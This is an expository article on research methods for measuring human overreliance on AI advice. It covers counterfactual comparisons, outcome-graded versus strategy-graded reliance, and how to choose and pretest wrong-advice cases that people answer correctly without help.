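# Selecting cases so that following wrong AI advice counts as overreliance

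## What a followed wrong answer can mean

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when a person should have made it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this as the common definition. Its examples include lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Researchers study overreliance mostly through experiments, showing people advice known to be wrong and counting how often they follow it. The count alone is hard to interpret because people sometimes make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its advice.

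### The basic experiment

A participant receives a case, which is a question, image or scenario whose correct answer the researcher already knows. An AI system gives advice that is right on most cases and wrong on some, and the participant makes the final decision. A wrong-advice trial is one participant's decision on one case where the advice is wrong. The agreement rate is the share of wrong-advice trials in which the final answer matches the AI's wrong answer. The set-up comes from older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" before deciding. Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge of AI versions to around 2020.

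*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical study. Its 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose one of five occupations for each person described. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above each biography. The researchers sorted the biographies into ten blocks of five and put one wrong prediction in each block, so every participant saw ten wrong predictions and the AI was right 80% of the time. They measured overreliance as the share of tasks in which a participant agreed with a wrong prediction, and noted that this "conforms to measures commonly used in related work".

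The researchers asked whether long series of tasks make people complacent. Among participants who did all 50 tasks in one sitting, the fitted line for overreliance rises from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. The sample is small and the estimates are rough. A more basic problem is that nobody in the study classified the biographies without the model. A reader could mistake a biography of a physician who mostly teaches for a professor's without the model's help, but would still count as overreliant if the model made the same mistake. The rise is also ambiguous, because participants spent less and less time on each task, and hurried readers make more mistakes of their own. The researchers shuffled the order of the blocks, so harder biographies did not pile up at the end, but only a group working without the model would have shown how much of the rise came from hurrying.

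Many studies count following wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person would have answered without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this the traditional view and found it in ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Thirteen of the 22 reported an overreliance score. The review included only studies that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate and excluded those that reported only agreement, so the wider literature probably uses plain agreement as its measure even more often. Definitions differ on what else overreliance should require, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) still defines it as accepting incorrect AI predictions.

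Plain agreement with wrong advice is a good enough measure for some purposes, such as comparing interfaces. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice on 43.8% of wrong-advice trials with one interface and on 35.4% with a richer one. If similar people decided the same cases under both, the gap of about eight points reflects the interface, because both rates include the mistakes people would have made anyway. But the agreement rates themselves, about 56% and 65%, include an unknown number of participants on whom the advice had no effect.

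### Four ways to arrive at the AI's wrong answer

To determine the advice's effect on a given trial, one has to compare the answer the participant gives after seeing the advice with the answer the same participant would have given to the same case without it. The following pairs are possible when the final answer matches the AI's wrong answer.

| Answer without the AI | Answer with the AI | What changed |
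|---|---|---|
| Correct | The AI's wrong answer | A right answer became a wrong one |
| The AI's wrong answer | The AI's wrong answer | Nothing |
| A different wrong answer | The AI's wrong answer | One error replaced another |
| A guess, or no answer | The AI's wrong answer | Uncertainty became a definite error |

The top row, a harmful switch, is what most people have in mind when they worry about overreliance. Someone who would have been right without the advice gives a wrong final answer after receiving wrong advice.

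In the row below, the participant commits a coincident error, meaning that the final answer matches the AI's wrong answer but the participant would have given it without the AI too. Such errors are common, because the cases an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets, on subjects from skin lesions to faked videos, to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time and gave the same wrong answer the other 53%, without having seen any advice. In ordinary advice experiments, by contrast, people who had answered correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time.

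*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, counts a participant as over-reliant whenever the participant is wrong on a question that the AI also got wrong. Even the control group, which saw no AI suggestions, therefore has an over-reliance rate, made up entirely of people's own mistakes. The groups that saw suggestions had significantly higher rates, so the wrong advice did harm, but only the difference from the control group's rate measures that harm.

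A participant can also switch from one wrong answer to another. This cannot happen with only two options, but with five occupations there are four ways to be wrong. The standard practice of recording answers only as right or wrong hides the switch. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tabulates the eight patterns that arise when the initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. In two of them, wrong advice is followed by a wrong final answer, and both traditionally count as over-reliance. One starts from a correct initial answer and the other from an incorrect one. Within the second pattern, a participant who had already made the AI's mistake looks the same as one who had made a different mistake and switched to the AI's. Neither becomes less accurate, but the advice changed the second participant's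 answer.

People who would have guessed are hard to classify because they have no settled unaided answer to compare with. A guesser picks the AI's wrong answer by luck half the time when there are two options and one time in five when there are five. People who would have declined to answer are easier to classify, and AI seems to affect them strongly. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. The advice must also have turned some would-be correct answers into errors, because in the conditions without stakes, people with the AI answered more questions than the baseline group but got fewer right. The advice therefore produced both harmful switches and wrong answers from people who would otherwise have abstained, and an agreement rate adds the two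 together.

None of the four pairs shows whether the participant behaved foolishly. Suppose a participant in the biography experiment knows that the model is right four times in five, and would get 35 of the 50 biographies right alone. Copying every prediction raises her score to 40, but it also gives her an overreliance score of 100% because she follows all ten wrong predictions. This is reasonable deference, which means following advice that was at least as likely to be right as the person's own answer, given what they could know.

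### The answer nobody sees

Sorting trials into these pairs is difficult because a researcher observes only one half of each pair. A participant who decides a case with the advice does not also decide it at the same moment without the advice.

Statisticians face the same problem when they ask what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) applies their methods to advice. In its model, a hiring manager has three "potential decisions" about each applicant: one if the algorithm recommends hiring, one if it recommends against, and one if it recommends nothing. We can observe only the decision she makes under the recommendation actually given. Suppose the algorithm wrongly recommends hiring a weak applicant, and the manager hires. She might have hired the applicant whatever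 the algorithm recommended. She might have hired without any recommendation, but would have obeyed a recommendation against. Or she might have planned to reject the applicant and changed her mind on seeing the advice. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, but the advice caused the bad hire only in the third. In the second case, she would follow either recommendation, but her deference does no harm with this applicant because she would have hired them anyway.

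*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) illustrates the distinction with invented numbers. Clinicians who read scans with an AI's help miss 40 cancers per 1,000 patients. They would have missed 30 of those unaided, so ten misses are attributable to the AI, and counting all 40 against it would overstate the damage fourfold.

Researchers have two main substitutes for knowing what a person would have answered without the AI. In the initial-answer design, the participant answers first, then sees the advice, then may revise. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this design in 20 of their 22 experiments, so many researchers who report plain agreement already have the data for a better measure. However, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, a trial on which the first answer already matched the advice gives no information about reliance, and committing to an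 answer may change how a person treats advice afterwards. The other substitute is a no-aid baseline, which is a group, phase or set of trials in which people decide the same cases without the AI. A separate baseline group shows what proportion of people would have been right, but not which individuals.

### The same agreement rate from two different experiments

Two hypothetical experiments show how much an agreement rate can mislead. One uses easy cases and the other uses hard cases. In each, 100 people see wrong advice from an AI, and 60 of them give the AI's answer. Another 100 people, recruited the same way, decide the same cases without the AI.

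| Out of 100 people | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 85 | 30 |
| Choose the AI's wrong answer without the AI | 10 | 55 |
| Some other response without the AI | 5 | 15 |
| Choose the AI's wrong answer with the AI | 60 | 60 |
| Excess agreement | 50 | 5 |

Excess agreement is the share of people who choose the wrong answer when the AI recommends it, minus the share who choose it without advice. It is 50 percentage points on the easy case and 5 on the hard one, although both experiments would show 60% overreliance. On the easy case, only 15 people in 100 would not have answered correctly alone, so at least 45 of the 60 who followed the advice must have given up a right answer. On the hard case, that minimum is zero.

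The difference matters most to someone testing a remedy. A perfectly effective warning label would lead everyone who sees it to give the answer they would have given alone. It would cut agreement from 60% to 10% on the easy case, but only from 60% to 55% on the hard one. With 100 people in each group, a five-point gap often arises by chance (the standard error is about seven points), so the researcher with the hard case would probably report that the label has no effect.

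Real experiments can be closer to the hard case than their headline figures suggest. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning problems of a kind that tempts people towards one particular wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which argued for that wrong answer on randomly chosen problems. Those who consulted it on such problems followed it 79.8% of the time. However, people without any AI got only 45.8% of the problems right. Accuracy on the faulty-AI trials was 31.5%, about 14 points lower. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of those trials, so they consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer in roughly 42 of every 100. The net loss of right answers was about a third of that. The comparison with the no-AI group shows that the faulty advice did harm, but considerably less than the 79.8% figure suggests.

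Four steps repair the measure, starting before the main experiment. First, the researcher chooses wrong-advice cases that most people get right alone and on which few would pick the AI's wrong answer unprompted. Second, the researcher sets the difficulty carefully, since a case can be so easy that nobody believes the wrong advice. Third, the researcher runs a no-aid baseline on the same cases, because guesses about what people find easy are often wrong. Fourth, the researcher stratifies the analysis by grouping trials or cases with similar unaided correctness and reporting each group, or stratum, separately. Pooling the easy and hard cases above would give an excess agreement of 27.5 points, which is not accurate for either kind of case.

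## Choosing the definition of overreliance the cases must test

A researcher has to decide what overreliance means before choosing cases, because a case that tests one definition can be useless for testing another. When participants know that the AI is right more often than they are, following its advice may be reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. A wrong-advice case can still show that the advice did harm, but it is weak evidence of whether participants trust the AI more than they should.

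### Grading by outcome and grading by strategy

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, separate two meanings of "appropriate reliance" that researchers often conflate. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. People rely appropriately when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and overrely when they accept incorrect advice. Strategy-graded reliance depends on what people could have expected beforehand. They rely appropriately when they accept advice from an AI that is more likely than they are to be right, and overrely when they accept advice from an AI that is less likely to be right.

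In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and accepts one from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The AI's answer turns out to be wrong. This is overreliance if judged by outcome, but the right choice if judged by strategy, because over 100,000 such decisions the AI would make about one mistake and the person about 40,000.

Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome for two reasons. First, nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. They ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was a mistake if the treatment then went badly. Second, identical decisions can get opposite grades. For example, a loan officer might accept an AI's predictions that two borrowers will repay, when their applications match in every recorded detail. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the officer is graded as having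 relied appropriately once and overrelied once.

The loan objection applies only when the visible facts leave the outcome open, such as whether a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend. In a logic problem or a maze, the correct answer follows from what is on the screen, so identical cases have identical answers. A researcher who wants to grade by outcome can avoid most of this objection by choosing such cases. The doctor objection is harder to avoid, because even a solvable problem takes effort and may be too hard for a particular participant, who then has no sign that the AI is wrong about this problem.

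Strategy grading has its own difficulty because an expectation depends on the information used to form it. Fok and Weld list several candidates: the AI's past record, the details of the case, the AI's answer in that case, and its explanation. A camera's automatic exposure usually works but can fail on snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A photographer who leaves it on in the snow has acted reasonably given the camera's overall record, but unreasonably if we think she should have known about snow. A researcher who grades by strategy therefore has to state which information participants ought to use and make sure they have it.

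Neither kind of reliance is the same as doing well. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and, working alone, are right 80% and 50% of the time. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right, and otherwise they decide for themselves. Avery's final accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%, yet both rely almost perfectly when graded by outcome. Blake's mistakes count as successes because Blake made each one after rejecting a wrong answer from the AI. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the person and the AI together by their overall accuracy.

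### Reliance as a choice between two answers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the strategy idea into something a researcher can calculate. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

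The condition after the bar removes coincident errors, but the researcher must know people's own answers to apply it. The initial-answer design records these directly. Where a dataset had no initial answers, Berger and colleagues estimated a similar rate from a control group. For each case, they took the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI, which is the most the advice could change, and calculated what fraction of that share it did change. In the two hypothetical experiments above, 90 of 100 unaided people disagree with the AI's wrong answer on the easy case and the advice changes 50 of their answers, a rate of 56%. On the hard case, 45 disagree and the advice changes 5, a rate of 11%, even though the agreement rate was 60% on both cases.

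Guo and colleagues define overreliance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's, knows how likely each answer is to be right in those circumstances, and always picks the likelier one. People overrely if they side with the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. Under this definition, following wrong advice once is never overreliance by itself, because the ideal decision-maker sometimes follows wrong advice too.

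The definition separates following the AI too often from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI on 20 two-option cases. The AI is right on 12 of them, and the clues on the screen are good enough for the ideal decision-maker to tell which. The ideal follows the AI on those 12 and gets all 20 right. The participant also follows it 12 times, but on 8 cases where it is right and 4 where it is wrong. She gets 12 right, the same as if she had always followed the AI. She doesn't overrely under this definition, because she follows the AI as often as the ideal does. Her whole shortfall is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. (They call the loss from following too often or too seldom reliance loss.) A researcher who looked only at the wrong-advice trials would see that she followed the AI on 4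 out of 8 and report 50% overreliance.

Something similar seems to have happened when Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They speculated that explanations failed to improve the results because the explanations led people to overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did side with the AI more often than the ideal would, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so a warning that made people generally more sceptical would have addressed only the small part of the problem. The ideal is difficult to estimate when every question is different, because a benchmark fitted to the same data overstates how well anyone could do, but a coarser version that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions.

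### What reviewers recommend and what researchers do

Raees and Papangelis found three scoring schemes in their 22 experiments, and these schemes label the same trials differently. Ten experiments took the traditional view. Another ten took an "appropriateness" view, which scores only trials where either the person's first answer or the advice is correct, but not both. Its score for wrong advice, relative self-reliance, concerns correct first answers that people keep. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

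| Trial with wrong advice and a wrong final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| First answer wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |

All three schemes count a harmful switch as a failure. They differ on cases where the person was wrong to begin with, which include coincident errors. Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers agree on common definitions, and suggest starting from trials where either the first answer or the advice is correct, but not both. They also want researchers to measure how much people rely on AI separately from whether they rely on it appropriately, and to assess participants' expertise and self-confidence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* already uses the narrower definition, counting over-reliance only when a person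 abandons a correct first answer after wrong advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues take a different approach because they study chatbots, whose output can be partly right and can influence a person over many turns. They recommend tracking reliance through a whole conversation, for instance by measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft, and recording other behaviour, such as whether users open the sources and how confident they are. Their most consequential proposal is to judge reliance by its results. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome, while underreliance would mean failing without the model when success required relying on it.

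That proposal's definition of underreliance includes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but its definition of overreliance doesn't. Under that definition, a student who uses a chatbot on an exam question and fails has overrelied, even if she would have failed alone. If the definition also required that she would have succeeded without the model, it would describe something very close to a harmful switch.

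*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, shows the trouble that grading by outcome can cause. Its 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. The researchers counted a correct final decision as appropriate reliance, and nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice. Appropriate reliance in this sense rose from 61.8% with the plainest interface to 66.9% with the richest. But people also followed wrong advice more often with the richest interface, as described above, so appropriate reliance and overreliance rose together.

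This can happen because the AI was right three times in four. People who follow such an AI more often gain more from its correct advice than they lose from its mistakes, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. A participant who accepted all of its advice would have scored 75% for appropriate reliance, higher than the average in any group. The researchers broke the results down by whether the advice was right and concluded that the richer interfaces had made people more compliant without making errors easier to detect. Overall, participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. Judged by strategy, they probably relied on the AI too little, but confirming this would require a measure of their unaided accuracy.

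### When deferring is the better bet

A little arithmetic shows when deference is reasonable. Let p be the probability that a person is right alone and q the probability that the AI is right. Assume that their errors are independent, that the case has two options, and that they disagree. Exactly one of them is then right. The chance that the AI is right and the person wrong is q(1−p), and the chance of the reverse is p(1−q). So once they disagree:

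Pr(AI is right) = q(1−p) / [q(1−p) + p(1−q)]

If a person is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, then over 1,000 cases only the AI is right in 180 and only the person is right in 80. The AI is right in 69% of these 260 disagreements, so deferring is sensible even though the person usually gets such cases right. If the person is instead right 95% of the time and the AI 74%, only the AI is right in 37 cases and only the person in 247. The AI is then right in 13% of disagreements, and someone who defers in them gives up a right answer about seven times in eight.

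The formula gives more than one half exactly when q is greater than p, so the better choice is whoever is right more often. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, using a model of how people judge news stories online. If a story is equally likely beforehand to be true or false, a user who weighs the evidence correctly follows the AI whenever it is at least as accurate as she is.

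They then compared the rule with data from an earlier experiment, in which people judged news stories in sequence and could see earlier participants' verdicts. The AI was right on 75% of the stories, and people working alone were right on about 51.5%. The best policy was to follow the AI every time, including on the stories it got wrong. Participants who saw the AI's prediction after forming their own view gave it only about half the weight of that view. Even so, when the AI was wrong, the groups' consensus was right well under half the time, compared with around 54% for groups without the AI. A conventional study would judge these people by outcome and report overreliance, because the advice led them to wrong answers, but judged by strategy they gave the AI far too little weight.

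With two options, the more accurate party is still the better bet in a disagreement when errors are not independent. People and AI systems often fail on the same cases, but when both get a two-option case wrong, they agree. More shared errors therefore remove equal numbers of disagreements that the person and the AI would each have won, which makes the remaining ones more lopsided. If the 80% person and the 90% AI are both wrong on 50 cases in 1,000, instead of the 20 that independence implies, the AI is right in 150 disagreements and the person in 50. The probability that the AI is right in a disagreement rises from 0.69 to 0.75. With more than two options, both can be wrong and still disagree, but under independence, comparing q with p still identifies the better bet.

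### What the participant could know

Choosing values for p and q is harder. A pretest can show that 95% of people get a case right without help, but a participant doesn't see that figure and knows only how sure she feels. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and recommends the wrong answer to two participants who both have the right one. One is 99% sure of her answer and the other is 60% sure, and both have judged their own chances accurately. Using those figures as p, the AI has an 8% chance of being right when it disagrees with the first participant and an 86% chance when it disagrees with the second. If both switch to the AI's answer, both switches are harmful, but only the participant who was 99% sure has acted unreasonably.

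High unaided accuracy therefore makes most switches harmful, but not necessarily unreasonable. To show that a switch was unreasonable, the researcher also has to ask participants how confident they are before they see the advice. Someone who is usually right but thinks she is guessing may be sensible to defer, given what she believes. Her mistake is then about her own ability, and a warning about the AI might not help her.

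The same goes for the AI's reliability. The researcher knows that the AI is wrong on this case, while the participant knows at most what the instructions told her and what she saw on earlier trials. Lu and colleagues show this formally by dropping the assumption that users know the true accuracies, so that the rule compares the weight a user gives the AI with the weight she gives her own impression. A participant told nothing about the AI's record may assume it is nearly always right. If she does, her deference reflects a false belief that the experimenter did nothing to correct.

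Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, state that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if they had enough information to work out, in principle, the best decision. Taking an umbrella when rain is forecast isn't a mistake just because the day stays dry. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that people had decided poorly in some way, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

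Knowing an AI's overall accuracy may not be enough for people to judge when to follow its advice. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people use a model that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. Participants learn that the model is 80% accurate, see a confidence score with each prediction, and lose 50 cents for every bad decision. Those who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. Hullman and colleagues reject this conclusion because participants never learn how often flights are delayed, and the confidence score describes how reliable the model is on flights with those features, whichever prediction it makes. A model that is 80% accurate overall might be right nearly every time it predicts an on-time flight and only half the time it predicts a delay, so even a perfect reasoner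 couldn't tell from the information given when to follow it.

A researcher studying unreasonable deference therefore has to tell participants how often the AI is right, or let them learn this over enough trials with feedback. If the rate differs much between kinds of answer, participants need to know the rate for each kind. The AI's actual accuracy in the experiment has to match what they were led to expect. Participants also need to know how the researcher will score them. The simple rule treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores the effort of working out an answer.

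### Which cases each definition needs

| What the researcher wants to show | Cases needed | Other measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| People end up with the AI's wrong answer | Any wrong-advice cases with a settled correct answer | None |
| Advice turned right answers into wrong ones | Wrong-advice cases that most people get right alone | Initial answers or a no-aid baseline |
| People deferred when they should have kept their own answer | Wrong-advice cases on which people's own chances clearly beat the AI's known accuracy | Initial answers, confidence before the advice, and what participants knew about the AI |
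| People side with the AI too often in general | Cases with right and wrong advice in a realistic mixture, with people disagreeing with the AI on both | People's own answers on every case |

The last two rows conflict. If a researcher analyses only wrong-advice cases that people get right on their own, the ideal level of reliance on those cases is zero, at least for someone who could spot the errors, so any deference will look excessive. To show that people rely on AI too much in general, the researcher also has to include cases where the AI is right and people tend to be wrong, so that people could also rely on it too little.

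### The case for counting outcomes

The simple outcome measure still has a good defence, because people often work alongside an AI specifically to catch its mistakes. A radiologist who accepts a wrong report from a system that is right 99.999% of the time has behaved reasonably, but the patient still goes untreated. A hospital that relies on human review for safety needs to know how many of the AI's errors get past the reviewer. If it ran a drill by adding known errors to the workload, it would count the ones that reviewers missed, however sensible the reviewers had been. Strategy grading could even hide the problem, because once the AI is better than the reviewer at everything the reviewer can see, accepting every report counts as perfect reliance even though the review catches no errors.

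Outcome grading also requires no theory of what participants knew or should have inferred. Two researchers with the same data will get the same agreement rate, even if they disagree about whether a participant should have known about the snow. That simplicity is very useful to a hospital deciding whether its reviewers are an adequate safeguard.

The outcome measure can't show that the advice caused the errors, or that the people who made them trusted the AI too much. Many researchers want to make one of those claims, and the choice of cases can help support them. Suppose 95% of people get a case right alone, and participants know from instructions and practice that the AI is right 74% of the time. Someone who gives up a right answer on this case to follow the AI has accepted wrong advice and made a harmful switch. If she was also fairly sure of her answer, she has deferred without good reason.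 A researcher who can include only one kind of wrong-advice case should look for cases like this.

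## Finding wrong-advice cases that people get right unaided

Cases that people get right and an AI gets wrong are scarce, because AI systems tend to make mistakes where people also struggle. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged examples on which an AI fact-checker was not very confident. Without its help, raters were right on 71.3% of the examples the AI judged correctly, but on 61.5% of those it got wrong. If a researcher had simply collected the AI's errors, unaided people would already have been wrong on almost 40% of the cases.

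The harder the cases, the weaker the evidence that people who err after wrong advice were overrelying on the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave people ten difficult visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI had solved six and failed four. Twenty people who worked without the AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right. People who saw the AI's answers did much better overall, but corrected its mistakes only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on what else the screen showed. These low rates are poor evidence that the AI misled anyone, since most people would probably have failed the same puzzles alone.

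### From candidates to a final set

To find cases that people get right unaided, a researcher first gathers candidates, confirms the correct answer to each, and sets the wrong advice the AI will give. The researcher then pretests the cases without the AI, drops those that fail the pretest, and checks the rest again on new data.

The pool of candidates has to be much larger than the final set. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) wanted sentences that readers could easily recognise as describing either a jacket or a laptop. They picked 129 sentences from a collection of product descriptions and had 54 crowd workers classify 20 to 30 each, with at least ten people judging every sentence. Only 35 of the 129 sentences were classified correctly by everyone who judged them.

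The researcher should confirm the correct answers before anyone else sees the cases. If the answer key is wrong, the AI's "mistake" may be correct, and a participant who accepts it will be wrongly counted as overreliant. Even published answer keys can contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of AI systems, and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. Wrong keys are especially common among the questions an AI appears to get wrong. If a key is wrong on 5% of questions and an AI is right on 95%, about half of the answers marked wrong will actually be right.

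Fixing the advice ensures that every participant sees the same wrong answer in the same words. A live chatbot might mislead one participant and correctly advise the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find elementary. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they answered only about 86% of the groups of related questions correctly every time. One solution is to store real outputs and show them to everyone, as in one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

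A pretest should differ from the main task only in leaving out the advice. The instructions, answer options, payment and any time limit should be the same. The pretesters should resemble the eventual participants and should never have done the task with the AI. The researcher should decide in advance which results will disqualify a case. Some cases pass by luck, especially in a small pretest, so the researcher should collect new unaided answers for the cases that pass, either from a second pretest or from people working without the AI in the main experiment.

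### Two numbers for each case

A researcher needs two numbers from the pretest for each case. The first is unaided accuracy, the share of people who answer correctly on their own and whom wrong advice could therefore mislead. The second is the share who choose the AI's wrong answer without seeing its advice, which estimates how many people will match the advice by coincidence.

Suppose a researcher is considering three cases, each with five possible answers. She wants cases where, without AI advice, at least 80% of people answer correctly and at most 5% choose the wrong answer that the AI gives. Suppose also that on each case, 30 people in 100 give the AI's answer after seeing it.

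| Out of 100 people | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 90 | 82 | 40 |
| Choose the AI's wrong answer without the AI | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| Choose another wrong answer without the AI | 7 | 1 | 57 |
| Choose the AI's wrong answer with the AI | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fewest people whose answer the advice changed | 27 | 13 | 27 |
| Fewest people who gave up a right answer | 20 | 12 | 0 |

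Case A passes both tests. Case B passes the accuracy test, but nearly everyone who gets it wrong makes the same mistake as the AI, so more than half of the 30 followers could have made that mistake without the advice. In case C, very few people reach the AI's answer alone, so the advice clearly influenced the people who gave that answer. However, most people get case C wrong unaided, so all 30 followers might have swapped one wrong answer for another.

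When a case has only two options and people must choose one, unaided accuracy is enough to work out how many people choose the AI's wrong answer on their own, because the two percentages add up to 100%. With more options, the researcher has to record which answer each pretester gave, because a file that lists only "right" and "wrong" doesn't show how many chose the AI's answer. That percentage matters most for moderately easy cases, because once 95% of people are right, at most 5% can be choosing the AI's answer.

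### Real errors, scripted errors and artificial images

A model's real errors are the ones its users will meet, and something in the case usually makes them plausible, but few of them fall on cases that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues looked for such errors by keeping a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They ended up with 321 questions that also met their other requirements. In the final test, 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual perception, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. Researchers can therefore find real errors on easy cases, but they would have far fewer to choose from in written material.

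It is often simpler to take ordinary cases that people get right and script wrong advice for them. Papenmeier and colleagues labelled their sentences by hand because they wanted all the mistakes in one version of the experiment to fall on easy sentences, and a trained classifier would probably have made mistakes on hard ones too. Scripting also lets the researcher choose the wrong answer after seeing the pretest results. If 85% of people correctly say "physician", 12% say "professor" and 3% say "teacher", then fewer participants would have given the advised answer anyway if the advice is "teacher" rather than "professor". But "teacher" may also be harder to believe, since so few people chose it unaided.

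Scripted advice may be advice that no real system would give. Raees and Papangelis caution that experiments with unrealistic AI systems may not reproduce how people behave with real ones. Longer advice is especially hard to script. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told a language model which answer to argue for in a conversation of up to five minutes, and report that some incorrect positions were hard to argue coherently. A participant who rejects an incoherent argument may still accept a mistake that a model makes on its own and explains well.

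Jones and colleagues also show how to select cases separately for each person. Their 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts were meant to be hard, and 90 students who answered them in a pretest got only 47% right. Accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%, so very few would qualify if questions were selected by the whole group's accuracy. But a person usually knows the answers to some questions that most people get wrong. In the main experiments, each participant first answered all 30 questions alone and rated their confidence. The researchers then chose five for discussion with the AI, mostly from that person's most confident answers, both right and wrong.

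If a participant answers a question correctly just before seeing wrong advice on it, following that advice means abandoning a correct answer, regardless of how hard other people find the question. However, one correct answer is weak evidence that she knew it, because someone guessing on a two-option question is right half the time. Using only answers given with confidence reduces this problem, but the results then apply mainly to people who feel sure of themselves, who may be harder to sway.

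The third source is artificial stimuli, such as an image generated with a known mixture of colours. Because researchers create the stimuli, they know the correct answer for certain and can adjust the strength of the evidence. Few people do such tasks outside a laboratory, so the results are harder to apply elsewhere.

### Thirty biographies that a classifier got wrong

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, used real errors and screened them with a pretest. They tested whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, and whether this depends on how hard the decision is. The task was the same as in the 50-biography experiment described earlier, also led by Zhang. The five occupations were teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. The advice came from a statistical classifier that was right on 89% of its test biographies.

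The researchers started with 30 biographies that the classifier had got wrong, one for each combination of occupation, gender and their own rating of difficulty (easy, medium or hard). Twelve volunteers then classified all 30 without seeing the classifier's answers. The researchers removed 11 biographies on which the volunteers' most common answer matched the classifier's wrong one, meaning that the classifier had made the mistake people were most likely to make anyway. From the remaining 19, they picked 14 that covered a wide range of difficulty.

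They had first tried asking people to rate the difficulty of each biography, but the ratings drifted as people saw more examples, and the extra question distracted them from the task. Instead, they measured how much people agreed with one another:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most common answer without the AI. With five options, *a* can't fall below 0.2, so the formula converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. The difficulty is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 0.5 if 60% do, and 1 if the answers are split evenly among the five occupations.

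This formula does not use the correct answer. If 90% of readers confidently choose the wrong occupation, the difficulty is 0.125 and the case counts as easy. The researchers acknowledge this, because they were interested in how hard it is to choose between answers. The screen required only that the most common answer differ from the classifier's, and with five options that answer could be a third occupation that was also wrong. For example, one of the 14 biographies describes a surgeon who looked after athletes during her fellowship. The classifier's answer was "professor", but a reader might well say "physician". In terms of the two-number rule, the researchers set a loose limit on the share choosing the AI's answer and no minimum for accuracy.

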